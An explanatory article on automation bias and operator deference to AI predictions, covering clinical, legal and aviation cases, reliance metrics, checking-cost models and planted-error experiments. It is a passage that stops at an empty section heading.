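# Operator deference to algorithmic predictions: whether users lose the ability or willingness to challenge AI outputs

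## Deference, override and the ability to challenge

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. A program estimates that a defendant will reoffend or that a scan shows a tumour, and a judge or radiologist decides what to do. Policymakers count on that person to catch the system's mistakes, and the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. Psychologists, computer scientists and lawyers have all studied whether people can catch those mistakes, and whether they keep doing so once a system is usually right.

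At St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, an AI system flagged an elderly emergency room patient with dangerously low blood pressure for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The hospital's protocol then required immediate intravenous fluids. Adam Hart, a nurse, saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and warned that her kidneys were not keeping up and the fluid could end up in her lungs. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, Hart refused, and a physician who overheard them ordered dopamine, which raised her blood pressure without adding fluid. In Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, the patient instead received a slow infusion of fluids. In both accounts, Hart objected, his supervisor told him to follow the protocol, and a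 doctor made the final decision. The hospital would not discuss the case but said that AI supports its teams' judgement and does not supersede it.

Hart was the *operator*, the person who receives a system's output and whose job is to decide whether to act on it. The charge nurse's instruction was to show *deference*, which means adopting a system's output in place of one's own judgement, whether or not the output is right. Hart's refusal was an *override*, a decision that departs from the output. An operator who acts on a wrong output makes a *commission error*. An operator who misses a problem because the system did not flag it makes an *omission error*, as when a nurse walks past a septic patient whose screen shows no alert. The Henderson case is not a clear example of a wrong output, because Scientific American does not report whether the woman had sepsis. The flag may have been right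 and only the treatment attached to it wrong.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to give automated output too much weight and discount evidence against it, is one of several causes of deference. People may also defer for good reasons, or without trusting the system at all. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank customer who distrusts an adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best available. They use it to distinguish reliance, which is observable behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude.

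The vocabulary comes from aviation research of the 1980s and 1990s, when airlines were handing navigation, fuel planning and fault detection to computers. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on four years of research, Skitka argued that aids meant to remove human error also created new opportunities for it. She defined omission and commission errors roughly as above. Her definition of a commission error covers two different lapses. Someone may follow the aid without checking the other instruments, or may see that they contradict it and follow it anyway. Making the instruments easier to check should reduce the first lapse but do little to prevent the second.

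### Willingness and ability

An operator who never challenges a system may be unwilling or unable to do so. Willingness depends on how much the operator trusts the system, how much effort it takes to check the output, and who gets the blame if an override turns out badly. Ability depends on the operator's knowledge of the system, skill at the task, time, and authority to act on doubts.

Hart was willing to object and had the clinical knowledge to do so, but he lacked the authority until the physician gave it to him. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, was in a similar position when an alert told her that a patient had sepsis. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, recounts that she was sure the alert was wrong and had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia, but hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol unless a physician approved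 an override. Beebe later worked with a chest-worn sensor that sent alerts about changes in vital signs without saying what the changes meant. This time she lacked information, because she could not get answers to her questions about the alerts from the device or her managers.

People may be able to challenge a prediction but unwilling to do so. A judge, for example, may have the whole file, years of experience and full legal authority to ignore a risk score, but follow it anyway because releasing a "high-risk" defendant who then reoffends would end up in the newspapers. Skitka's student volunteers faced no such publicity, but they still followed most of an automated aid's wrong prompts, even though they knew that their gauges were always accurate and the aid was not.

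Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, break the matter down more finely. Their starting point is that oversight exists to reduce risk, and they ask what a person must have in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

- *Causal power*: some available action would actually avert the harm.
- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation to see that the risk is there and which action would reduce it.
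- *Self-control*: the person can choose that action and carry it through, which includes being able to keep paying attention.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk.

The first two conditions are about ability and the last is about willingness. Self-control involves both. If watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, it seems wrong to call the wandering a choice. Sterz and colleagues also warn against "pseudo-options" that give the operator no real power, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the operator's interventions by default. On the fourth condition, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may not be able to stop someone with bad or conflicting motives, but holds that satisfying, motivating work makes good intentions more likely.

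The ability and willingness to challenge a system also affect each other. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study in which people oversaw a system and a drone crashed, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These are self-reports, so they don't show that participants actually knew less, but people who cannot change an outcome could plausibly stop trying to understand it. In the other direction, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

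The distinction between being unable and being unwilling to challenge a system matters mostly for remedies. Beebe was already sceptical, so training in scepticism would not have helped. A new power to override would do nothing for the judge, who already has that power and does not use it. Yet both cases would appear in a database as a recommendation with which the operator complied.

### What happens when operator and system disagree

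Researchers can tell whether an operator is using judgement only if they know what the operator thought before seeing the output. Schemmer and colleagues therefore use a procedure from research on human advisers, in which the person decides, receives the advice, and decides again. If the task has two possible answers and the first decision differs from the advice, one of the two must be right. The operator can then switch or stay, which gives four outcomes. Switching to a right output is correct reliance, and refusing it is *under-reliance*. Switching to a wrong output is *over-reliance*, and refusing it is a correct override.

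Suppose an operator and a system disagree at first in 100 cases. The system is right in 70 of them and wrong in 30.

| | Operator switches to the output | Operator keeps the first answer | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output right (70 cases) | 60: correct reliance | 10: under-reliance | 86% |
| Output wrong (30 cases) | 24: over-reliance | 6: correct override | 80% |

The operator accepts 86% of right outputs and 80% of wrong ones. The gap between these figures measures how well the operator tells right outputs from wrong ones, and six percentage points is very little. In a sample this small, chance alone could easily produce it. Someone who accepted outputs at random, at the operator's overall rate of 84%, would accept about 59 of the right outputs and 25 of the wrong ones, almost the same result.

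The 16 overrides reduced the number of correct decisions. Ten replaced a right answer with a wrong one and six corrected a wrong answer, so the operator made 66 correct decisions, compared with 70 if they had accepted every output. A second operator who also accepts 60 of the right outputs but only 6 of the wrong ones makes 84 correct decisions, more than the system or the operator would have made alone.

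If we add 400 cases in which operator and system agreed from the start, the first operator's final decisions match the output in 484 of 500 cases (97%), and the second operator's in 466 (93%). A manager could not tell from those percentages that one operator was adding a good deal and the other was making the results slightly worse. Even an operator who never switched would show 80% agreement. The 400 cases don't measure reliance, because the operator would have given the same answer without the system. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) excludes such cases from its measures for the same reason.

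*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used some version of the decide-then-revise procedure. But eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often they switched, and neither figure can show on its own whether the reliance was appropriate. Twenty of the 22 experiments recruited lay people or crowd workers, so even the well-measured results come mostly from people who do not make such decisions for a living. Outside the laboratory, a court or hospital that shows the score before anyone has recorded a view cannot fill in the table at all.

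*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to the worked example, but with real people. The 240 participants, who had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, judged whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right in exactly 75% of cases. Participants who saw only the overall verdict followed 68% of the right outputs and 56% of the wrong ones. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical specifications, each with an explanation, and they followed 77% of the right outputs and 65% of the wrong ones. The gap between the two rates hardly changed, from about 12 points to 13. Accuracy rose from 62% to 67%, but only because people agreed more often with a system that was usually right, and it stayed below the 75% they would have scored by following every output. Across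 the whole experiment, about twice as many overrides rejected a right output as corrected a wrong one. Mishra and colleagues did not record participants' judgements before showing them the advice, so the acceptance rates include people who would have reached the same verdict alone, and the share who were swayed is unknown.

The scoring itself is also open to objection because it judges operators by results they could not have known. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and proposes a strategy-graded alternative, under which deferring is appropriate whenever the system can be expected to do better than the person. By that standard, an operator who accepted all 100 outputs in the example might have acted appropriately, even in the 30 cases that went wrong. The four outcomes still help show whether someone can tell good outputs from bad, but not whether someone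 who can't was wrong to defer.

### Challenge from inside, appeal from outside

*Operator contestability* is the degree to which the person using a system can question, test and reject its output. The idea owes much to *Shaping Our Tools*, in which Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan define contestability as "the ability to challenge machine predictions" and develop it for professionals, above all lawyers who use predictive software to sort documents in litigation. They think transparency and explanations are too weak a goal, because a professional can receive an explanation and remain passive. In their view, professionals need information about training data, inputs and decision rules, and a way to probe the system and register disagreement while they work. One of their examples is a tool for psychotherapists whose designers wanted users to be able to trace each prediction back to what produced it.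 Kluttz and colleagues present contestability as a research agenda and acknowledge that there is no settled set of techniques for it.

An affected person's right to appeal a decision is different from an operator's ability to challenge an output. US credit law, for instance, entitles a rejected applicant to the main reasons for the refusal. Such rights apply after the decision and outside the system that helped to produce it, and the person who holds them has usually never seen the output.

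An appeal is weaker when the operator could not challenge the output. For example, a benefits caseworker may receive a fraud score without seeing which facts went into it, stop the payment and write "high risk" in the file. When the claimant asks why, the caseworker can give no further reason. If the score rests on a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name, the claimant does not know to dispute it, and the official who hears the appeal may have only the same score and a colleague's signature to review. A caseworker who could see the inputs might have caught the mistake, or at least recorded what the decision rested on. An appeal can also come too late, as it would have for the woman in Henderson, who could have appealed only after the fluid had gone in.

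Appeals are still necessary. Claimants know things about their own lives that no caseworker does, and operators with full power to override will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, as the operator in the table did.

### How firmly the evidence establishes automation bias for AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, treats automation bias as a risk to human autonomy. It makes firmer claims about older automation than about AI. It states as established that people in settings such as aviation and task monitoring overlook problems an automated system fails to flag (omission errors) and act on its incorrect advice (commission errors). *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the earlier experiments, also found both errors when decision aids were imperfect. For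 AI, Bengio and colleagues say that "there is evidence" of the bias in highly automated tasks and in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and that evidence from tasks done with generative AI has accumulated since their January 2025 edition.

In one experiment, 2,784 participants checked suggested annotations labelled as coming from an AI. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. The large sample makes this good evidence that effort and attitude affect people's willingness to correct an AI. It is weaker evidence about nurses or judges, for whom a missed error does far more harm than a wrong annotation.

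Bengio and colleagues say only that the size and duration of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and the operator's accountability. They have little evidence on long-term effects, including any loss of people's ability to do the task without AI, and researchers outside AI companies have limited access to records of how people use these systems. The evidence that automation bias occurs with AI is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how often it causes errors in a particular hospital or court.

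## Why people stop checking, and when deferring is right

Researchers give four main reasons why operators stop challenging a system: their attention goes to other work, checking takes effort, they treat the system as an authority, and they expect more blame for overriding its output than for accepting it. Several of these can apply at once, but they lead to different predictions about who will defer and what would change that behavior.

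### Attention, effort, authority and blame

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* links complacency, the tendency to miss faults in an automated task that one would notice when doing it by hand, to doing several tasks at once. Manual work competes for the operator's attention, and a system that seldom fails is the easiest to neglect. If this is the main cause, operators should miss more errors when they are busy and when the system has a good record, and reducing their other work should help. But multitasking cannot be the only cause. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias even in people with a single task, such as interpreting a heart trace or looking for cancer on a scan.

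Skitka's explanation was that people use an automated prompt as a shortcut to save the effort of gathering and weighing the information themselves. If so, they should check more when the evidence is on the same screen than when they have to request a file, whatever they think of the system.

If operators instead defer because they think the system knows better, showing them contrary evidence may not help. In an experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, 84 students rated the same reasoning as more objective and rational when they thought it came from a computer rather than a human adviser. In an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, participants used another player's record to judge whether that player would cooperate with them. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% cooperated anyway without advice, and 44% did so when an AI recommended it. The same advice from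 a human expert had no significant effect.

The effort of checking and the computer's perceived authority probably matter in different conditions. In one of Skitka's studies, people who believed that computers make better decisions were only slightly more likely to follow wrong prompts. In an earlier study, where the contrary information was easy to reach, the same belief strongly predicted compliance. When checking takes no effort, deference depends on whom the operator believes. People who have seen an algorithm make a mistake can also lose trust in it, and sometimes reject it even though it outperforms them.

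People could defer to an AI to avoid blame, even if they don't trust it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided against the radiologist when no AI was involved, half did when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it. The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but disagreeing with a correct AI was much riskier than agreeing with a wrong one. Some participants were also told how often the AI's all-clears were wrong. When both had missed the bleed, this information cut the share siding against the radiologist to a third, which made agreeing with the AI even safer.

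Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up with 282 mock jurors that suggests a partial solution. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reading the scan once, with the AI's warning already in view, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the warning. Recording a decision before seeing the AI's output and then revising it also lets researchers see what an operator thought, though it requires a second reading. Grayson Baird, a co-author, said that radiologists who overrule an AI and turn out to be wrong will have it held against them. That gives them a reason to go along with its warnings, which leads to more follow-up scans and tests for patients.

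The participants were members of the public reading invented cases, so the percentages do not predict verdicts, but the direction of the results fits earlier work on treatment advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults scenarios in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and the patient came to harm. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) summarises the American evidence as showing that lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI advice. But a clinician who follows a wrong recommendation may also be liable for misdiagnosis, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The review also reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's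 National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

If operators defer mainly to avoid blame, we would expect them to defer even to systems they distrust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers in which many doubted that risk-assessment tools were reliable but preferred to use them anyway, because the tools reduced the personal and professional risks of a decision. We would also expect operators to override a system more often when doing so is the cautious choice. A radiologist who ignores an all-clear and orders another scan risks little blame, as does a judge who detains a defendant with a low risk score. Ignoring a warning is more likely to get them into trouble. Limited attention and the wish to save effort would not explain this difference on their own.

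### When a check is worth making

Sometimes an operator is right not to check. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *h* the chance that a check would find the error, *L* the loss if it gets through, and *c* the cost of checking. A check is worth making when

*p* × *h* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a caseworker takes 5 minutes to check a case and catches half of the system's errors, and each missed error takes 400 minutes to correct later. If the system is wrong in 10% of cases, a check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.5 × 400 = 20 minutes of later work. If it is wrong in 1% of cases, a check saves only 2 minutes, less than the 5 it takes. Checking saves time overall only when the error rate is above 2.5%.

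| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Average saving from a check | Worth 5 minutes? | Errors that get through per 1,000 | Total cost, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 minutes | Yes | 50 | 25,000 |
| 30 | 6 minutes | Yes | 15 | 11,000 |
| 20 | 4 minutes | No | 20 | 8,000 |
| 10 | 2 minutes | No | 10 | 4,000 |

People have good reason to check a system less as it improves, even if they aren't bored, lazy or overawed. When the system improves from 30 wrong outputs to 20, the caseworker stops checking, so more errors get through than before, but the total time lost to checking and errors still falls. An auditor who counted only the errors would correctly conclude that the caseworker had become less vigilant, but ordering the caseworker to resume checking would waste time overall.

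Real operators also choose how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which each further minute is equally likely to reveal a remaining error. In its example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it wastes 600 minutes. Under the paper's formula, a worker should check a draft for about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts are wrong and for less than one minute if 1% are. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. In this model, a more accurate system saves checking time but doesn't reduce the share of errors that go out until it is good enough to leave unchecked.

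Lijo also calculates what happens when a worker misjudges the error rate. Someone who believes it is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of working time per task but loses 33.5 minutes once the missed errors are counted. Someone who overestimates it tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. If this is roughly right, overestimating the error rate is safer than underestimating it. Lijo tested the prediction on AI reviewers rather than people. When the reviewer was given an error rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. People might react less mechanically to a stated rate.

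Operators have less reason to check when they don't bear the full loss from an error. Suppose only a tenth of the 400 minutes comes back to the caseworker and the rest falls on the claimant and the appeals office. At an error rate of 10%, a check now saves the caseworker 2 minutes on average, and it won't look worthwhile to them until the system is wrong more than a quarter of the time. Making operators answer for some of the loss seems to help. Skitka and colleagues found that holding people accountable for their accuracy or overall performance reduced both omission and commission errors, while holding them accountable for a separate tracking task did not. Blaming operators only for overrides has the opposite effect, because an operator who finds a possible error then risks blame for acting on it.

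Checking can also take nearly as much work as deciding. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, contrasts extracting fields from documents, where a tool can pay for itself even if someone reviews every output, with judgement-heavy work, where it cannot. A clerk can compare an extracted date with the original in seconds, but a caseworker who wants to know whether a family is "high risk" has to redo most of the assessment. For such decisions *c* is high from the start, and it rises further if an employer has cut staff because of the tool's savings.

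The rule above also treats each output separately, but in tasks with many steps, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models this for AI agents and places a check at nearly every step when each has a 70% chance or less of being right. At 70%, ten steps would all be right less than 3% of the time if errors were independent.

In practice the operator rarely knows *p*. Lijo calculates that an operator would have to check 352 consecutive drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.85%, the point at which checking stops being worthwhile in his example. The rate may later rise, for example because the system is used on a new kind of applicant, and an operator who no longer checks has no way of noticing. Somebody therefore has to keep checking a sample, even when no single check is worthwhile on its own. *p* is also an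 average, so an operator who knows that a system does badly on self-employed applicants should check those cases and may sensibly leave the others alone.

### How overrides can add errors

Checking can do harm, because an operator who looks closely at a correct output will sometimes overturn it. The checking rule doesn't account for this.

Suppose a system gives 50 wrong outputs in 1,000 cases. An operator catches 60% of them, which removes 30 errors and leaves 20. The same operator wrongly overturns 4% of the 950 right outputs, which adds 38 errors. The total is now 58, eight more than if the operator had accepted everything. If the operator wrongly overturns only 1% of right outputs, that adds about 10 errors and the total falls to about 30. Because right outputs are so common, wrongly rejecting a small share of them can outweigh the benefit of catching most of the wrong ones. In this example,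 the operator reduces total errors only by wrongly overturning fewer than about 3.2% of right outputs.

The more accurate the system, the harder it is for an operator's overrides to reduce errors overall. If 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, an operator who catches 60% of them removes 6 errors, but wrongly overturning 1% of the 990 correct outputs adds about 10. The same operator's overrides reduced errors when the system was less accurate, and they now increase errors even though the operator is just as skilled and careful. A judge who keeps overriding a more accurate risk tool can also add more errors than they remove.

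Counting errors treats them as equally serious, which they often aren't. If the 30 corrected errors were missed brain bleeds and the 38 new ones were unnecessary second scans, a hospital should gladly accept the exchange. It would be much harder to defend if the 38 were people wrongly refused benefits. An organisation should therefore judge its operators' overrides by which mistakes they remove and which they add, which a target for the number of overrides doesn't measure.

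### The control problem

Some philosophers use the term *control problem* for the tendency of people supervising a reliable system to become complacent, over-reliant or too unsure of themselves to intervene. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves the operator to monitor the system, which people do badly. The computer may work too fast or be too complicated for anyone to follow. Attention fades after about half an hour of watching a screen where little happens. As operators come to trust the system, they assume it cannot fail, and the skills they need to take over weaken without use.

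On this view, the danger is greatest with systems that are good but not nearly perfect. Operators watch a system closely if it often fails, and their inattention does little damage if failures are extremely rare. In between, people pay less attention even though the system still makes serious errors. The philosophers think training and instructions do little to prevent this, so for high-stakes decisions they would avoid having a person merely monitor such a system. Alternatives include waiting until the system is nearly perfect, or splitting the decision so that software handles the parts it does almost flawlessly and people handle the rest themselves.

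One example is a claims system that New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation planned in 2018. The software could approve a simple injury claim but could not decline one. Incomplete, unusual or complex claims went to staff. Because the software never refused anyone, staff did not have to watch a stream of mostly correct refusals for the occasional wrong one. The software could still approve a claim wrongly, which would cost the scheme money but would not leave an injured person without cover.

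The argument is less convincing where it treats "better than human" and "nearly perfect" as similar standards. A system that errs in 5% of cases beats a professional who errs in 10%, but it still produces 50 wrong outputs in every 1,000, and a person who can recognise some of them can still help. A more reliable system can also be safer even when people don't check it. In the caseworker example, a system that is wrong 10% of the time lets through 50 errors per 1,000 when the caseworker checks everything, while one that is wrong 1% of the time lets through 10 when nobody checks. The philosophers would allow a plainly imperfect tool mainly as a second opinion, where it has information or methods that the person lacks.

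Organisations can keep operators alert by planting errors, which are wrong outputs inserted on purpose to see whether people catch them. Operators then encounter more errors, but the system itself gets no worse, provided that someone removes the planted errors they miss.

### Whether deference is wrong in itself

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that deference can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the error rate. They distinguish two lapses within Skitka's definition of a commission error. In *weak* automation bias, the operator doesn't look at the contrary evidence, which is negligent if that evidence was available. In *strong* automation bias, the operator sees the evidence but still follows the system, treating its judgement as more authoritative than their own. The argument is mainly about the strong kind.

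Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a radiologist whose system classifies a lung nodule as benign. The radiologist sees that the nodule has spiky edges and that the patient has smoked heavily, both well-known warning signs, and concludes that it is probably not benign, but discharges the patient anyway, believing that the system must be more reliable. They argue that someone who does this is no longer acting on their own beliefs, and so is not acting autonomously.

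They concede that this does not cover a radiologist who is unsure and trusts the system more. Their second argument, for that case, is that trust should weaken as evidence of mistakes builds up, and when it never does, there is reason to doubt that the operator is still exercising the ability to revise beliefs. Their third argument is that if an employer demands a long justification for every override and none for agreement, operators may gradually stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide.

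Jovchevski and colleagues take a separate consideration, the duty to judge, from the debate over autonomous weapons. When a decision could kill or gravely harm someone, a person's role is to weigh the reasons particular to that case. The system's general reliability is a reason to trust it, but they think it cannot justify the decision on its own because it is not specific to the patient or target.

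Now suppose the system is more accurate. In 1,000 scans, it makes 50 mistakes and a radiologist working alone makes 100, with both wrong on 20 of the same scans. If each scan has only two possible readings, they disagree on 110 scans, and the system is right on 80 of them. Unless the radiologist can tell those 80 from the other 30, always keeping to their own reading gives 50 more patients a wrong result than always deferring would.

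Jovchevski and colleagues accept part of this. They say deference may be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks that people cannot verify at all or within a reasonable time. But the radiologist in their example can see the warning signs, so this concession does not settle that case. The first autonomy argument looks weak here. A radiologist can consistently think that a nodule looks malignant on the visible signs and that it is probably benign given a more accurate system's output. People reason this way whenever they revise a first impression because of a laboratory test.

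It matters more whether the operator knows something the system did not take into account. An accurate system has probably allowed for the spiky edges, which are in the image, but it may never have received the smoking history. If it didn't, the figure of 80 right answers in 110 disagreements is a poor guide to this patient, and the radiologist has a good reason to override. Similarly, Hart could see from the bedside that his patient in Henderson had a dialysis catheter. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a loan officer who knows that a scoring system learned from data with too few gig workers, but who still defers to its "high-risk" label for an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income. Deferring there is a mistake even if the system beats loan officers on average. But operators can act on this distinction only if they know what went into the output, and many do not.

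The loan officer example also relies on hindsight. Jovchevski and colleagues say the officer was biased if the decision "proves to be incorrect", but the officer's reasons were equally poor if the applicant went on to default. They judge an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in a similar way. In that experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own first assessment. The switch improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse, and Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias. The experts could not know which switches would help. Because more switches hurt than helped, there is some evidence that switching was a poor policy with that AI, but this does not show that anyone gave up their autonomy in the cases that went wrong.

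Greater accuracy does less to weaken the argument about duty. Jovchevski and colleagues think an error by a person who merely defers is morally worse than the same error by a system openly given authority to decide, because the person was there to make sure that someone exercised judgement. If a hospital finds that its radiologists cannot improve on the system, it would be more honest to let the system decide routine cases and have radiologists check a sample than to have them sign off every scan. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the affected person is owed. A patient with a lung nodule mostly wants the right diagnosis, but a defendant facing detention may also be entitled to a reason based on his own conduct, which a risk score's accuracy alone does not provide.

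## Experiments that plant errors in predictions

Researchers can rarely tell from hospital and court records what people would have decided without an algorithm's prediction, so they often run experiments with planted errors. They give people a set of cases, each with a classification, score or grade, some of them wrong, and count how often people accept the wrong ones.

The count of mistakes needs a comparison, because people also make mistakes unaided. Comparing them with a group that has no system shows whether the system made them worse. But a wrong suggestion from a colleague might have misled them just as badly, so this comparison can't show whether the effect is specific to AI. To test that, researchers have to show everyone the same wrong suggestion and change only its stated source. Some of the apparent conflict between these experiments arises because they use different comparisons.

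### Flight simulators

Skitka used this design in the 1990s with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center. In one study, 80 undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

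Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18, so the omission errors came from having the aid and not from the difficulty of the task. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They did this even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

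Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, they got 83 right and the others got 72. That gain more than made up for what they lost to the planted errors.

In a follow-up with 48 pairs and 48 individuals, having a second person watch the same screen had no measurable effect on either kind of error, although the co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to work on. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used the method with professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, and Skitka reports that the problem persisted in two-person crews.

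### Radiologists reading mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten of these ratings were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
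|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was. Every image came with a suggestion, so the study doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions on their own. The errors were also planted, and real software might not make the same ones.

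*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) dealt with both problems. Ten readers from the British National Health Service's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the system got wrong, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 false alarms. The median reader found 71% of the missed cancers working alone but 39% with the AI, which had flagged nothing. Eye-tracking showed that readers' eyes also settled on these images slightly less often when they had the AI.

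The false alarms had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 21% of those cases alone and 39% with the AI, even though the AI had marked something suspicious in each. If readers had simply followed the AI's marks, that figure should have fallen. This may be because the AI gave each marked area a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and low scores reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone. The AI scored its marks on that image between 10% and 35%, and only two readers marked an area after seeing them.

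These radiologists accepted the AI's result when it flagged nothing but dismissed many of its flags, which doesn't fit the idea that radiologists defer mainly to avoid blame. However, they were reading a test set, so they faced no risk of being sued, and the study was a pilot with only ten readers.

### Physicians who could see the outcomes

A doctor who sees at once whether patients recover might notice failing predictions sooner than someone who reads mammograms, who may wait years to learn of a mistake. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with 105 physicians from an online survey panel. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients for a made-up disease with a new drug of unproven effectiveness. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the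 label, chose whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

The "high" and "low" labels were meaningless, since 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups. The physicians still gave the drug to 89% of the "high" patients and only 56% of the "low" ones. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both, the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug. Their average rating was about right for the "low" patients, at 51, but too high for the "high" patients, at 69.5.

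Following the labels also made them look accurate. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 "low" patients, purely because fewer "low" patients got the drug. A physician who remembered only how many in each group recovered would conclude that the AI had been right.

To discover the error, the physician had to compare about 27 treated patients in one group with about 17 in the other. In samples that small, chance alone makes two recovery rates differ by ten percentage points or more about half the time. Sixty patients are enough to rule out a very large difference in sensitivity but not a modest one, so a physician who initially believed the label had some reason to still partly believe it at the end.

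That excuse is weaker in the second experiment, in which another 118 physicians used a drug that did nothing. 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "high" patients and 47.2 for the "low" ones, though the correct rating for both was zero. On average they left about 26 of the 60 patients untreated and could see that most of these recovered anyway. Vinas and colleagues attribute the mistake partly to an *illusion of causality*, in which a treatment seems to work because people give it often and patients often recover. Physicians who gave the drug more often also tended to rate it more highly.

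Vinas and colleagues concede that following the labels may have been sensible. The disease was invented, so the physicians had no knowledge to check the AI against, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Nobody told them whether the AI had been tested, and they may have assumed it had. But these reasons justify their treatment decisions better than their ratings, which were supposed to reflect the results they had just seen.

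In the first experiment, how far physicians followed the labels did not measurably depend on their general attitude to AI or on how reliable they thought this system was. It is therefore unclear whether the labels' influence had anything to do with AI. The same team had earlier given the task to members of the public without describing the labels as coming from an AI, and the false labels misled them too.

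### Whether the source matters

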